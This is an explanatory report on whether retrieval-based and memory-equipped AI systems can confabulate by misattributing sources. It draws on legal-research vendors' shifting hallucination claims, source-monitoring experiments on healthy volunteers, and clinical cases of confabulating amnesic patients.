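# Can memory-based AI systems confabulate by misattributing their sources?

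## What the claim says and what counts as confabulation

Confabulation means giving a false account as memory or fact, with no intent to deceive and no sign of knowing that it is false. Doctors use the word to describe patients with certain kinds of brain damage, and psychologists have extended it to healthy people. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text by predicting one likely word after another, and some of that text is fluent but false. Most people call such output "hallucination".

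A common remedy for confabulation is to give the model a store of information to consult, such as a library of court decisions, a company's files, or a record of earlier conversations. Research on human memory gives a reason to doubt some developers' conclusion that such a system cannot confabulate because the facts are in the store and the model has nothing to invent. People often remember something correctly but mistake where it came from, an error psychologists call source misattribution, and they can then give a false account made entirely of true material. Whether a machine can do the same depends on how its makers built it and exactly what they claim for it.

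### Three designs

A small firm, for example, keeps its letters in a digital archive. On 3 March supplier A offered the firm a part for 40 euros, and on 5 March supplier B offered the same part for 45. A buyer asks the system what supplier B charges. People apply the claim to three designs, all of which write records to a store, search them when a question comes in, select a few, and answer. The designs differ in how many of these four steps produce new wording.

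The simplest design is a search system that returns stored text word for word. It compares the question with each letter, either by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks the letters and shows the top few. It may well put supplier A's letter first, since the two letters are nearly alike, but the buyer sees a genuine letter with A's name at the head and can notice the mistake. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, worked in roughly this way for years, returning answers that its editors had written in advance. In *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, the launch post for the company's first generative tool, the product director Erik Lindberg described the change: "we're generating a new response just for your question".

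That newer design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches for and selects passages as before, but then adds them to the model's context window, the text the model has in front of it when it answers, and the model writes the reply. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024), a Stanford test of legal research tools, describes this as an "open-book" setting. A bare model asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* answers from its parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and holds in its weights. If the case is obscure, it may give a plausible but wrong year. A RAG system looks up the case first and adds the record to the model's context.

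The model still composes the sentence, so with both suppliers' letters in its context window, it can write that supplier B charges 40 euros and link to supplier A's letter. Developers usually add an instruction to stay within the supplied passages. A typical wording, from the memory-software company Mem0, is "Answer the user's question using ONLY the following context." The model processes this instruction as additional text, which doesn't remove its parametric knowledge.

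An agent with a memory store also adds new wording at the start of the process. An agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly so it can use tools and continue work over many steps or conversations. Its context window cannot hold everything, so the agent writes to an outside record and reads from it later. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes one such product. The software extracts standalone items from a conversation, classifies each as a fact, event, instruction or task, and gives it a topic key. A new fact supersedes an old one with the same key. The software then indexes the items, and at recall it runs several search methods in parallel.

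Suppose such an agent reads the firm's letters in March and stores the note "the supplier offers the part at 40 euros". The note is true but omits the supplier's name. In June the agent finds the note and tells the buyer that supplier B charges 40 euros, when the offer came from supplier A. Or suppose the agent stores both suppliers' offers under the key "part price". The later offer then replaces the earlier one, leaving no record of supplier A's offer in the store.

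Developers disagree about how much of this rewriting, known as memory consolidation, to allow. Cloudflare keeps the raw messages verbatim next to the extracted items. Adler and Zehavi (2026) argue in *Storage Is Not Memory* against any extraction at the writing step, because a system cannot later recover what it discarded before it knew the question. Their system stores events verbatim and puts the effort into retrieval. Mem0 accepts rewriting but adds safeguards. One separates facts the user stated from facts the model inferred, and admits an inference to the store only after explicit verification. This is a rule of source monitoring, the judgement of where a remembered item came from, and Mem0's need for it suggests that stored content can mislead.

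### Three versions of the claim

Vendors and commentators have made claims of quite different strength about these designs and seldom distinguish between them, so it helps to name each claim.

- *The existence claim*: the system cannot cite a document that does not exist.
- *The support claim*: the system cannot say what its store does not support.
- *The immunity claim*: the system cannot confabulate at all.

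LexisNexis, the other large American legal publisher, made the existence claim with some care. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen, the company's vice president of product management, wrote that "our promise is not perfection" and that no generative tool could deliver complete accuracy. She promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which covers only citations that carry a link. The software compares each case it cites with the company's own collection, and Wellen told users to check any unlinked citation themselves. Legal IT Insider's *Professor Perrin and Lexis+ AI* reports that the product referred a law professor to "Section 15.07 of the Canada Legislation", which does not exist. The product gave no link for that citation, and the professor found that the cases and statutes it did link were all real.

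*The Retrieval-First Memory Bet, Re-examined*, by the maintainer of mnemo, a memory database for agents, makes the same point more generally. It compares mnemo with a newer method in which a model generates memories on demand instead of fetching them. Such a model can produce a memory that nobody stored. A retrieval system can return the wrong entry, the maintainer writes, but "it cannot return an entry that does not exist". He is describing the search step, and he concedes that search by similarity often fetches an outdated version of a fact.

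The support claim covers the content of answers as well as whether their sources are real. Lindberg made it for Westlaw when he said of hallucinations, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw", along with checks to ensure that answers are "grounded in good law". In *The Real Reason AI Hallucinates*, Mohamed, chief executive of the agent-memory seller Memvid, defends the claim by arguing that models hallucinate when they have to fill gaps. He says a well-built memory records the limits of what is known, so that if it lacks a piece of information, "the system knows it's missing" and can decline to answer. This argument applies to questions whose answers are absent from the archive. It does not apply when an archive contains two similar letters, because the search still returns something and the system detects no gap.

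Mem0 takes both sides on whether retrieved facts prevent hallucination. It warns that grounding, the practice of supplying those facts, "doesn't guarantee zero hallucinations", and it lists ways a model can contradict a correct passage it has been given. Later it says the model "cannot hallucinate" hard facts such as a refund period, because they come from direct database lookups. A lookup determines which facts reach the model, but the model can still contradict them in its answer, as Mem0's own list of failures shows.

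The best-documented case of the immunity claim comes from Casetext, a legal software firm that launched its assistant CoCounsel in March 2023 on top of OpenAI's model GPT-4. Casetext's *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys, thousands of hours* calls GPT-4 the "brain" of the product and the firm's legal databases its "memory". It argues that GPT-4 fabricates because its only source of information is its own memory, which is dated and full of unreliable material, and that CoCounsel supplies a better one. It adds that the engineers have "instructed" the platform to base its answers on actual passages or not to answer, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate". The argument thus moves from an instruction to respect the support claim to a claim of immunity. The same post mentions an alert process that screens CoCounsel's output for potential inaccuracies before users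 see it, a sensible precaution that suggests errors are still possible.

Others make the claim more bluntly. The Product Hunt listing for *verifiable-memory* advertises "Memory for AI agents that can't hallucinate" and a rate of 0%, but the project had two followers, so the listing shows only that somebody makes the claim in this form. *Most RAG Hallucinations Are Retrieval Failures* (Shi, 2026), an article for programmers, has the subtitle "Fix retrieval, and the model has nothing left to make up", although Shi concedes in the body that retrieval does not prevent every hallucination and recommends a further check on the answer. The Today's General Counsel headline *Lexis+ AI Transforms Legal Work but Does Not Hallucinate* extended a promise about linked citations to the whole product, although a LexisNexis executive says in the article that a lawyer must still review the output.

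Magesh and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which a user asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The product named *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision, and cited it correctly. But Judge Brinkema wrote that opinion, which was unpublished and hardly notable. The error probably arose in the search step. The plaintiff was called William Luther, and the word "judge" occurs nine times in an order of some 900 words, which made the text resemble the question. The existence claim holds in this case, but the support claim fails because nothing in the store connected the decision with a Judge Wilgarten.

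### How the legal vendors changed their wording

Legal publishers' past claims are better documented than most, partly because courts began to sanction lawyers who relied on invented cases. Damien Charlotin (2026), who keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, compared archived copies of the companies' web pages with the current ones in *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. He expected to find that vendors had promised perfection and then retreated. The main vendors had been more cautious than he expected, though most had still overclaimed and later retreated from those claims, at least implicitly.

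LexisNexis made the most visible change to its wording. Its launch announcement for Lexis+ AI in October 2023 advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Wellen's post repeated the phrase the following May. The Stanford test then found that both publishers' products still hallucinated. In its response, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis changed the launch wording to "authority-backed linked legal citations", but a little further on in the same response it still promises that linked citations are hallucination-free. Wellen's post was revised more quietly. It is still dated 3 May 2024, but its title is now *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations*, and it describes the citations as "verified and reliable". Charlotin noticed that the web address still contains the old phrase and that the Australian edition kept the original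 text. By then, a party in an American case had quoted the original paragraph to explain relying on Lexis+ AI, and the attorney was fined $3,500.

In August 2025, LexisNexis sorted AI citation errors into wholly fabricated citations, real citations with a wrong account of the case, and real cases with fabricated quotations (LexisNexis, 2025). It said the first kind is often the easiest to detect, and told lawyers to vet every linked citation before using it. Checking that a case exists catches only the first kind, so the company in effect admitted that its 2023 promise covered the least of the three problems.

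Thomson Reuters made its claims less directly. It bought Casetext in August 2023 and inherited CoCounsel, whose website had said that the product "does not make up facts". In its own launch post for Westlaw, the company told readers to check the sources, even as Lindberg said that the tool avoided hallucinations. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, was even more careful at the launch. In LawNext's *Major Thomson Reuters News* (2023), he called hallucination-free "a relatively low bar" because an answer can be free of hallucinations and still be wrong. A few months later, he told the same outlet that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the Stanford team had applied this quote to a different Thomson Reuters product from the one he meant. The team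 then added the product he meant to its test.

Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, stopped framing the problem as hallucination. People often define that term narrowly as fabrication, he wrote, and customers should worry at least as much about true statements from real cases that are wrong for the question. He expected it to be "quite some time" before answers were free of errors, with or without RAG. Colbert (2026), in *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It*, describes what Thomson Reuters offers in place of the old assurance: a ledger that records whether the software read each source it cites, and a function that shows each assertion beside the relevant passages. *From capability to confidence*, the company's history of the product, now presents hallucination risk as a design constraint "from day one" and credits CoCounsel with not overpromising. That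 account is hard to reconcile with what Casetext published in 2023.

Smaller firms moved in the same direction. Charlotin found that vLex had assured users that its tool Vincent would refer only to real cases, but later built its marketing on the motto "trust but verify". CourtAid's blog spoke in December 2023 of "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination", a phrase the company does not seem to have used again. The start-up UnlikelyAI led with "hallucination-free" in mid-2025 and has since dropped it. Harvey is the exception, since it published its hallucination rate and, so far as he could find, never promised zero. Charlotin looked only at written marketing, and he suspects that sales staff were more optimistic in person. His evidence doesn't measure how often the products fail, but it does show that companies with access to their own error logs stopped claiming that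 their products were immune to hallucination.

### What confabulation means

*Hallucination-Free?* criticizes marketing material for often leaving "hallucination" undefined, so that buyers cannot tell which risk has been removed. "Confabulation" also needs a clear definition. Wiggins and Bunin's entry in StatPearls, an archived medical reference, defines it as generating a false memory without intending to deceive. The patient believes the statement, hence the old description "honest lying". Confabulations can be small, such as a wrong birthday, or fantastic. Some are provoked, as when a clinician asks who the forty-fourth president was and the patient gives a wrong name when the right reply would have been "I don't know". Others are spontaneous and come up in ordinary conversation.

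The entry offers two ideas about what causes confabulation. One is that patients fill gaps in their memory. The developers' argument assumes this, since a database that filled the gaps would remove the reason to confabulate. The other is that spontaneous confabulation comes from confusing chronology, and the entry lists "temporal context confusion" among the errors that memory tests may identify. A patient who mistakes an event from another period of life for one from last week has the memory but misdates it, and a larger store of memories would not correct the date.

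Confabulation differs from lying, hallucination, delusion, amnesia and ordinary error. A liar knows that the statement is false. A person who hallucinates, in the medical sense, has a sensory experience of something that is not there. Delusions are false beliefs and need not involve memory, though Wiggins and Bunin allow that delusions and confabulations may lie on one spectrum. Amnesia leaves a gap in memory but does not fill it. Error is a much broader category than any of these. Someone who adds up a bill wrongly, or who accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake and names the newspaper, is in error but has not given a false account of what they remember or where it came from.

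On these grounds, a psychologist's essay, *"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, recommends replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" for language models. The model has not misperceived the user's question, so its errors are unlike false perceptions. They are more like answers to provoking questions, with plausible detail and no intent to deceive. The essay adds that using "hallucination" loosely stigmatises people who really have hallucinations. In Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), Pablo Arredondo, a legal technology expert at the company, reports that some researchers dislike "hallucination" for another reason, which is that "the exact same process" produces the good answers and the bad ones. This objection applies equally to "confabulation" if the word means a separate mechanism that switches on when the model goes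 wrong, but not if it means a kind of output.

### Whether a machine without beliefs can confabulate

The obvious objection to saying that language models confabulate is that the clinical definition mentions belief. A confabulating patient believes the story, and Wiggins and Bunin add that confabulation helps the patient maintain a coherent sense of self. A language model, on most accounts, has no self, and it is at best disputed whether it believes anything. The essay that recommends the word also observes that language models work from statistical relations among words and not from declarative memories, the kind that people can recall and state. This supports the objection, because a system with no memories can hardly have false ones.

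That last point is much weaker when an agent has a memory store. The agent retrieves records from the store and reports what they contain, and anyone can compare the report with the records. The word "confabulation" therefore fits memory-based systems better than the chatbots without memory stores that writers first proposed it for.

Clinicians cannot inspect a patient's beliefs either, so they rely on a false account, the patient's presentation of it as memory, and the absence of any sign that the patient knows better. All three can be checked in a machine, and a definition that requires only these is a functional one. Researchers already work with such definitions. *Honest Lying* (2026) studies agents that write themselves a lesson after each failed attempt at a task and keep it for the next. According to Paper Notes' summary, the paper counts a stored lesson as confabulated if and only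 if it fails to mention the object that the task was about. A program can apply that test to a log file without determining what the agent believes. The test is crude, since a lesson that names the right object but misreports what happened to it would not be counted as confabulated.

Human judges can apply a broader category of confabulation with little disagreement. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, a paper on long-term conversational memory, three annotators independently labelled 500 test questions, separating confabulations from omissions. An omission is a response that correctly indicates that the model failed to retrieve something. The annotators' agreement was 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Confabulations occurred even when the correct answer was in the loaded context.

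In this report, a system confabulates when it gives a false account, presents it as remembered or drawn from a source, and produces no internal signal of the error. The account may be false about the content or about where the content came from. A signal is something the system acts on by declining to answer, lowering its stated confidence or raising a flag. A faint statistical trace that a researcher could later extract from the model does not count. The definition applies to the whole system, whichever component caused the error. Shi argues that when the search step fetches the wrong section of a security standard and the model answers from it with a citation, the retrieval is at fault and the model has worked correctly. That may be right as a diagnosis for engineers, but the user has still received a false account with a source attached.

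Applied to the firm with the two suppliers, the definition sorts the possible outputs like this:

| What the system does | Confabulation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shows supplier A's letter, unaltered, when the buyer asked about B | No | It returned the wrong item but gave no account of it |
| Says that it can find no offer from B | No | This is an omission, and the buyer knows to look further |
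| Repeats a misprinted price from B's letter and cites that letter | No | The error is in the store, and the report of it is faithful |
| Says that B charges 40 euros and cites A's letter | Yes | Real content, assigned to the wrong supplier |
| Says correctly that B charges 45 euros, but cites A's letter | Yes | The price is right and the account of its source is false |
| Says that B charges 38 euros and cites a letter that nobody wrote | Yes | Both the content and the source are inventions |
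| Says that one supplier charges 40 euros and that it cannot tell which | No | It signals the uncertainty about the source |

Only the invented letter would make the existence claim false. The two answers that cite supplier A's letter refer to a real document, so both would pass a check that the document exists.

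## Experiments on healthy people who remember the content and mistake the source

The buyer who hears that supplier B charges 40 euros gets a real price attributed to the wrong supplier. Psychologists have produced this kind of error in healthy volunteers for about half a century, in experiments where the researchers know exactly what each person saw, read or imagined. The results bear on the developers' premise that a system which holds the facts has nothing left to invent, because many volunteers held the facts and still gave false accounts.

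### How people decide where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives the standard explanation, a single framework for eyewitness errors, unconscious plagiarism and fiction mistaken for fact. Its central idea is that people infer where a memory came from, because the memory carries no label naming its source. They base the inference on how much they can still see or hear of the memory, whether it comes with a time and place, what they felt, and whether it bears traces of the mental effort of imagining or working something out.

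An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of deciding whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it. A memory of swallowing a tablet should include the taste, the glass of water and the kitchen. A memory of planning to take it should include fewer of these details and more of the planning. But someone who takes the same tablet in the same kitchen every day can easily mistake yesterday's memory for today's, since it includes all the details expected of a memory of taking the tablet.

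Most of these judgements are quick. For example, a person vividly remembers something and assumes they saw it. A deliberate check is slower and draws on other knowledge, such as whether they were at home that morning. People also vary in how much evidence they demand. Schacter, Norman and Koutstaal (1998) point out in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* that lax standards make people more likely to accept a fantasy as a memory of a real event.

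Schacter and colleagues also trace source errors to storage. The brain has to bind the features of an episode together as it happens. If it does this badly, the person later retrieves a fragment without knowing how or when they acquired it. Even when binding succeeds, it can omit the detail that would have identified the source, much as the agent's note in the earlier example recorded a price of 40 euros without the supplier's name. When episodes overlap heavily, people may remember their common features but lose the details that distinguish them. Errors can also arise at retrieval, when a cue matches the wrong episode.

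The framework gives a reason to expect source errors in any system that works out the source from the content, either because it never stored source labels or because it doesn't use them. It doesn't imply that every machine must make these errors, because a database, unlike human memory, lets a developer store a label with every item.

### Errors in which only the origin is wrong

Johnson and her colleague Carol Raye coined the term "reality monitoring" for judging whether a memory came from the outside world or from one's own mind. In a 1979 experiment, they and two co-workers showed volunteers pictures two, five or eight times and asked them to imagine each one two, five or eight times. The volunteers then estimated how often they had seen each picture. Nuest (1993), in *And That's the Way It Was?*, a master's thesis on eyewitness memory, reports that people with good visual imagery were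 worse at telling seen pictures from imagined ones than people with poor imagery. The framework predicts this result, because a richly imagined picture leaves a memory with the qualities of a seen one.

Johnson, Foley and Leach found a similar pattern with voices in 1988. Their volunteers imagined words in their own voice or in another speaker's voice, and later had to say which words the speaker had really spoken. They did better if they had imagined the words in their own voice. The memory task was the same in both cases, and the difference came from how closely the imagined voice resembled the real one.

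#### Misleading information after an event

The best-known experiments concern witnesses. In 1975 Elizabeth Loftus showed volunteers a videotape of a car accident and then asked some of them how fast a white sports car had been going when it passed a barn, although the tape showed no barn. A week later, these volunteers were more likely than the others to say they had seen one. In 1978 Loftus and two colleagues showed slides of a red car at either a stop sign or a yield sign, then asked a question that presupposed one of the two signs. When the question mentioned the sign the volunteers had seen, 75% picked out the correct slide afterward. When it mentioned the other sign, only 41% did, below the 50% expected from guessing.

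Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* describes the effect as replicable but notes that most of the research uses variants of one procedure, in which people witness an event, receive misinformation and take a test.

The explanation has been more contentious. Loftus first proposed that the new information overwrites the old, and Nuest compares this to saving an altered computer file under its original name. On that view, the witness makes no source error, because they accurately report what is in a record that is now false. The same applies to an agent that reports from its memory after replacing supplier A's offer with supplier B's.

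McCloskey and Zaragoza challenged this account in 1985. Their volunteers saw a hammer in a slide and then read about a screwdriver. The test asked them to choose between hammer and wrench, rather than between hammer and screwdriver. If the screwdriver had overwritten their memory of the hammer, they should have done worse than volunteers who had not been misled, but they did as well. In other experiments, people read the misleading text before they saw the scene. The suggestion still had an effect, although there was no memory of the scene for it to overwrite. These results do not rule out that the original memory is sometimes damaged. Chandler (1989) used McCloskey and Zaragoza's kind of test with pictures that were harder to tell apart, different sections of the same lily pond, and found that the intervening picture did reduce accuracy.

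Lindsay and Johnson (1989) tested the source explanation directly. Volunteers looked at a picture and then read a text about it. Half read an accurate text, and half read one that mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Within each half, some people answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture, while others said whether it had appeared in the picture, the text, both or neither. According to Nuest, the misleading text caused errors on the yes/no test, but the effect disappeared when people had to name the source.

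This is strong evidence for a failure of source monitoring, because volunteers on both tests had read the same text and presumably stored the same things. Those who took the yes/no test could have worked out where the objects came from but didn't. They seem to have treated an object's familiarity as proof that they had seen it.

The yes/no test asked whether an object was "present in the picture", so a volunteer might have said yes to something they knew they had only read about, trusting the text to be accurate. Lindsay and Johnson therefore ran a second experiment, which asked people whether they remembered *seeing* each object, and got the same results. For that experiment they also reworded the source test, whose original instructions might have warned people that some objects appeared only in the text.

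Nuest suspected that the source test had worked only because it came so soon after the picture, whereas real witnesses may testify years later. He repeated the second experiment with a one-week delay, and the source test still prevented the effect. He also found that people with strong visual imagery remembered the picture better but were more vulnerable to the misleading text. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports a similar experiment with 128 older people, in which those who took the yes/no test were misled but those who took the source test were not.

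Asking people about the source does not always prevent mistakes, though, because they can name the true source and add a false one. Schacter and colleagues describe people who correctly remember that a later question mentioned an event and still believe that they saw it on the tape. People often picture a suggestion when they think about it, and they can then mistake the mental picture for a memory of the tape.

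#### Other people's ideas

Unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, is the same kind of error with ideas. Brown and Murphy (1989) had people in small groups take turns naming members of a category, then asked each person to recall their own contributions. Some of the answers people recalled as their own had come from others in the group minutes earlier, so they remembered the content correctly but mistook its source.

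In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) extended this research to people who write with a chatbot. They gave 184 adults in the United States and Britain eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants noted five ideas per problem in a few keywords. They worked alone on half of the problems and took the ideas for the other half from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They then wrote a sentence about each of the forty ideas, alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. Nobody told them that a memory test would follow, and fewer than one in ten guessed it.

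About six days later they saw their forty sentences again, mixed with twenty that they had never seen. Whenever they recognised a sentence, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, answered the same question about the wording, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Overall, they gave the right source for 65.8% of the ideas and 72.8% of the sentences. A statistical model of the answers shows how much depended on the combination:

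| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source | Confidence about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| With chatbot | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Alone | With chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

(The overall figure for sentences is lower than any of the four in the table, presumably because it also counts sentences that people failed to recognise.)

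The most striking result is in the second row, where volunteers who had taken an idea from the chatbot and written the sentence themselves later claimed the idea as their own more often than not. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was practically the same whether they were right or wrong, so nobody could have used it to find the mistakes. This comes close to confabulation as defined earlier.

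The 92% score without the chatbot partly reflects guessing, so the lower score with it doesn't show that using the chatbot wiped out an accurate memory. Someone who always answered "my own" would score 100% in the first row and 0% in the second. A rough calculation separates memory from guessing. Suppose people truly remember an idea's source with probability *m*, the same in both rows, and otherwise guess "my own" with probability *g*. Then *m* + (1 − *m*)*g* = 0.924 for their own ideas, and *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*) = 0.377 for the chatbot's. Adding the two equations gives 1 + *m* = 1.301, so *m* is about 0.30 and *g* about 0.89. This means people remembered the source of fewer than a third of these ideas and answered "my own" for nearly all the rest. Zindulka and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model to all four combinations together and estimated that people truly remembered the source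 of 39% of ideas and 62% of sentences.

The test probably encouraged the guess. It showed people their sentences but not the original keywords, so anyone who recognised their own prose had reason to infer that the idea was theirs too. The volunteers had also put effort into developing the idea, and according to the framework, people take traces of mental effort as a sign that they thought of something themselves. Many described making such inferences, and about 58% mentioned using style to decide who had written a sentence, including whether the English was British or American. A reader with no memory of the sentences could use the same clue, which shows how far a judgement about a memory's source can depend on things other than the memory.

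### Errors in which the content was never there

In all the experiments described so far, the volunteers had encountered the content somewhere. They had read about the screwdriver, and the chatbot had proposed the idea. Other false memories concern things that no experimenter presented.

Roediger and McDermott produced false memories in 1995 by reviving a procedure that Deese had published in 1959. Students heard a list of words, such as *drowsy*, *bed*, *tired*, *pillow* and *rest*, that were all related to a theme word, *sleep*, which was not on the list. On a later recognition test, students in some conditions falsely recognised the theme word more than 70% of the time, nearly as often as they recognised words they had heard. They were just as confident about the theme words. When asked whether they recollected hearing a word or only found it familiar, they said they recollected the theme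 words as often as the real ones. Robinson and Roediger later found that the effect grows with the number of related words on the list.

Schacter and colleagues consider two explanations, and only the first makes this a source error. People may think of *sleep* while they listen to the list and later forget that the word came from their own head. In that case they stored the word but failed at reality monitoring. Alternatively, the related words may blur together, so that people retain the gist of the list but few of its details. They would then reconstruct *sleep* from the gist without ever having stored it. Mather and colleagues (1997) found that false recognition was stronger when experimenters presented the words one theme at a time than when they mixed the themes. Both explanations predict this, because grouping makes the theme more obvious and the words harder to keep apart.

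An AI agent makes the first kind of mistake when it writes its own inference into its memory store and later reports it as something the user said. An inspector could find that inference in the store with the wrong label or none. If a model instead blends several similar records into a new statement, the store would not contain that statement. Better labels would help with the misattributed inference but would do little to prevent blending.

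People can also attribute a false memory to a specific source. In some of the Mather group's tests, different speakers read out different lists. When students falsely recognised a theme word that nobody had said, they were usually willing to attribute it to one of the speakers. They chose the speaker who had read the related list more often than chance would predict, so they were drawing on accurate knowledge of who had read which list, not simply guessing.

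The chatbot study contains a milder version. Volunteers claimed to have worked on 18% of the new sentences about problems they had never seen, and on 39% of those about problems they had seen. The experimenters put a proper name in each new sentence about a problem volunteers had seen, so that it would not resemble a volunteer's own answer. The names may also have made these sentences easier to reject. Volunteers who claimed to have worked on a new sentence then said whether its idea and wording were their own or had come with AI support, and every possible answer was false.

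### How far people can correct these errors

Healthy people can often avoid source errors when prompted to check where a memory came from. A question about the source was enough in Lindsay and Johnson's experiments, and a warning can also work. Christiaansen and Ochalek (1983) showed people slides of a shoplifting and then gave some of them a misleading account of it. Forty-five minutes later, the researchers told half of the misled group that the account had been misleading, and these people corrected their answers. They still had the accurate memory and enough information to tell it from the false one.

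False memories of theme words are harder to reduce. True memories of list words come with slightly more detail about how the word sounded and what the listener thought at the time. But when two research groups asked students to examine their memories for such details during the test, errors fell only if words from different themes had been mixed together, not if the lists had been grouped by theme. A careful check at retrieval can only use differences that the memories preserve. Israel and Schacter (1997) added such a difference by showing a distinctive drawing with each word on the list, and false recognition fell sharply.

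People also overestimate how well they remember sources, which makes them less likely to check without a prompt. In the chatbot study, volunteers overestimated their accuracy by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that rules on disclosing AI use cannot depend on writers' memory, and recommend that writing software log who contributed what. Their volunteers had no access to chat histories, which many real users could consult.

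These errors are much milder than those of confabulating patients. The volunteers wrongly placed an object, a word or an idea in an otherwise accurate memory of a real event, usually when answering an experimenter's question. They did not tell unprompted false stories about their lives or act on them. The experiments show that source errors occur in people whose memory works normally, but they cannot explain why some patients build whole false episodes and resist correction.

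## Patients who build false accounts from real memories

Patients who confabulate in this way usually have amnesia, a severe loss of memory that leaves other abilities largely intact. Most of the research concerns two causes. The first is Korsakoff's syndrome, in which a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after decades of heavy drinking, destroys the ability to form and recover memories. The second is a ruptured aneurysm (a bulge in the wall of a blood vessel) on the anterior communicating artery, which joins the left and right arteries that supply the inner front part of the brain. The bleeding and its complications can damage the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes.

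Amnesia alone does not make people confabulate. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a receptionist who confabulated profusely when she came into hospital but stopped within about a month. After three months without alcohol, her IQ was 115, but her memory score was still below 50, on a scale where 100 is average. Something besides memory loss had produced her false accounts and had since resolved.

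### Two patients

*The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman, Patient 1, in a Swiss rehabilitation unit. Some weeks after an aneurysm on her anterior communicating artery burst, she packed her suitcase one morning and went to say goodbye to a nurse. She explained that she had to look after her little boy, who had not eaten yet. Her children were all adults, and she regularly got upset when staff told her so. She once left a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace, and she walked into another patient's room because she took it for her living room. After four months without improvement, she moved to a closed unit.

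She really had been the mother of a small boy, about thirty years before. The only false part of her story was that it applied to that morning.

Kopelman's Patient C, a 61-year-old man with Korsakoff's syndrome, shows the same displacement over a wider range of facts. When he came into a London hospital in the early 2000s, he said the year was 1976. He also said he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster and had been working as an aircraft technician the year before. Both statements had once been true, and he had held the job about thirty years earlier. In a standard interview about his life, he scored full marks for childhood facts and zero for recent ones. When Kopelman's team asked about his time in the Air Force, he became much more fluent and described the chief technician's arm badge.

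C's beliefs did not all fit 1976, however. He gave his age as 42, when he would have been about 35 that year. He named Margaret Thatcher as prime minister and Richard Nixon as president, but Nixon resigned in 1974 and Thatcher took office in 1979. C had combined real facts from different years into a present that never existed. Other statements had no obvious origin in his past. He said his brother had moved abroad and they had long been out of touch, although the brother was visiting him every week.

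### Spontaneous and provoked confabulation

Clinicians disagree about whether spontaneous confabulation is just a more severe form of the provoked kind. Many earlier studies could not answer this because they defined spontaneous confabulations as the more elaborate or grandiose ones, which made them more severe by definition. An examiner also cannot rule out that some remark prompted a story. Schnider and colleagues therefore classified patients by their behaviour. A patient who talked of giving a speech to parliament counted as a spontaneous confabulator only if he acted on it, for example by packing a suitcase for the journey.

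Six of their 16 amnesic patients met this criterion. To measure provoked confabulation in all 16, the researchers read out a list of words several times, asked the patients to recall it, and counted intrusions, which are recalled words that weren't on the list. Patient 1 produced none, and was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list. Patient 16, a woman with a head injury, produced 37, yet she never confabulated in conversation or acted on a false belief. Each kind of confabulation can thus occur without the other, which suggests that they have separate causes.

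Patient 16's false words are also a clear case of source misattribution. Most came from other memory tests, some taken days earlier. She remembered the words but not which test they came from.

In a later study from the same research group, *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) divided confabulation further. They tested 29 amnesic patients for four forms: intrusions on a word list, false answers to questions ("momentary" confabulations), confabulations that patients act on while disoriented, and fantastic stories that could not be true. Ten patients acted on their confabulations. Five of them repeatedly tried to leave for work, and another believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, even though they visited him regularly. Intrusions were unrelated to the other forms and to every cognitive measure in the study. Momentary confabulations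 were associated with several problems, including inflexible thinking. If the forms have different causes, some of the disagreement described below arises because researchers used one term for different kinds of patients.

### Whether the patients are filling gaps

The oldest explanation, which the developers assume in their argument, is that patients fill gaps in their memory, perhaps to avoid embarrassment. Schnider and colleagues tested it with fifteen questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?". Nobody can remember an answer to these questions, so a patient with a general urge to fill gaps should invent one.

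Healthy volunteers answered 0.8 of the fifteen questions on average, amnesic patients who did not confabulate spontaneously answered 1.1, and spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2. The difference was not statistically significant, but only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, so it could easily have missed a moderate tendency. Two of the five answered none of the questions, which shows that a person can confabulate and act on it without a general habit of filling gaps. Two others answered more than any healthy volunteer did.

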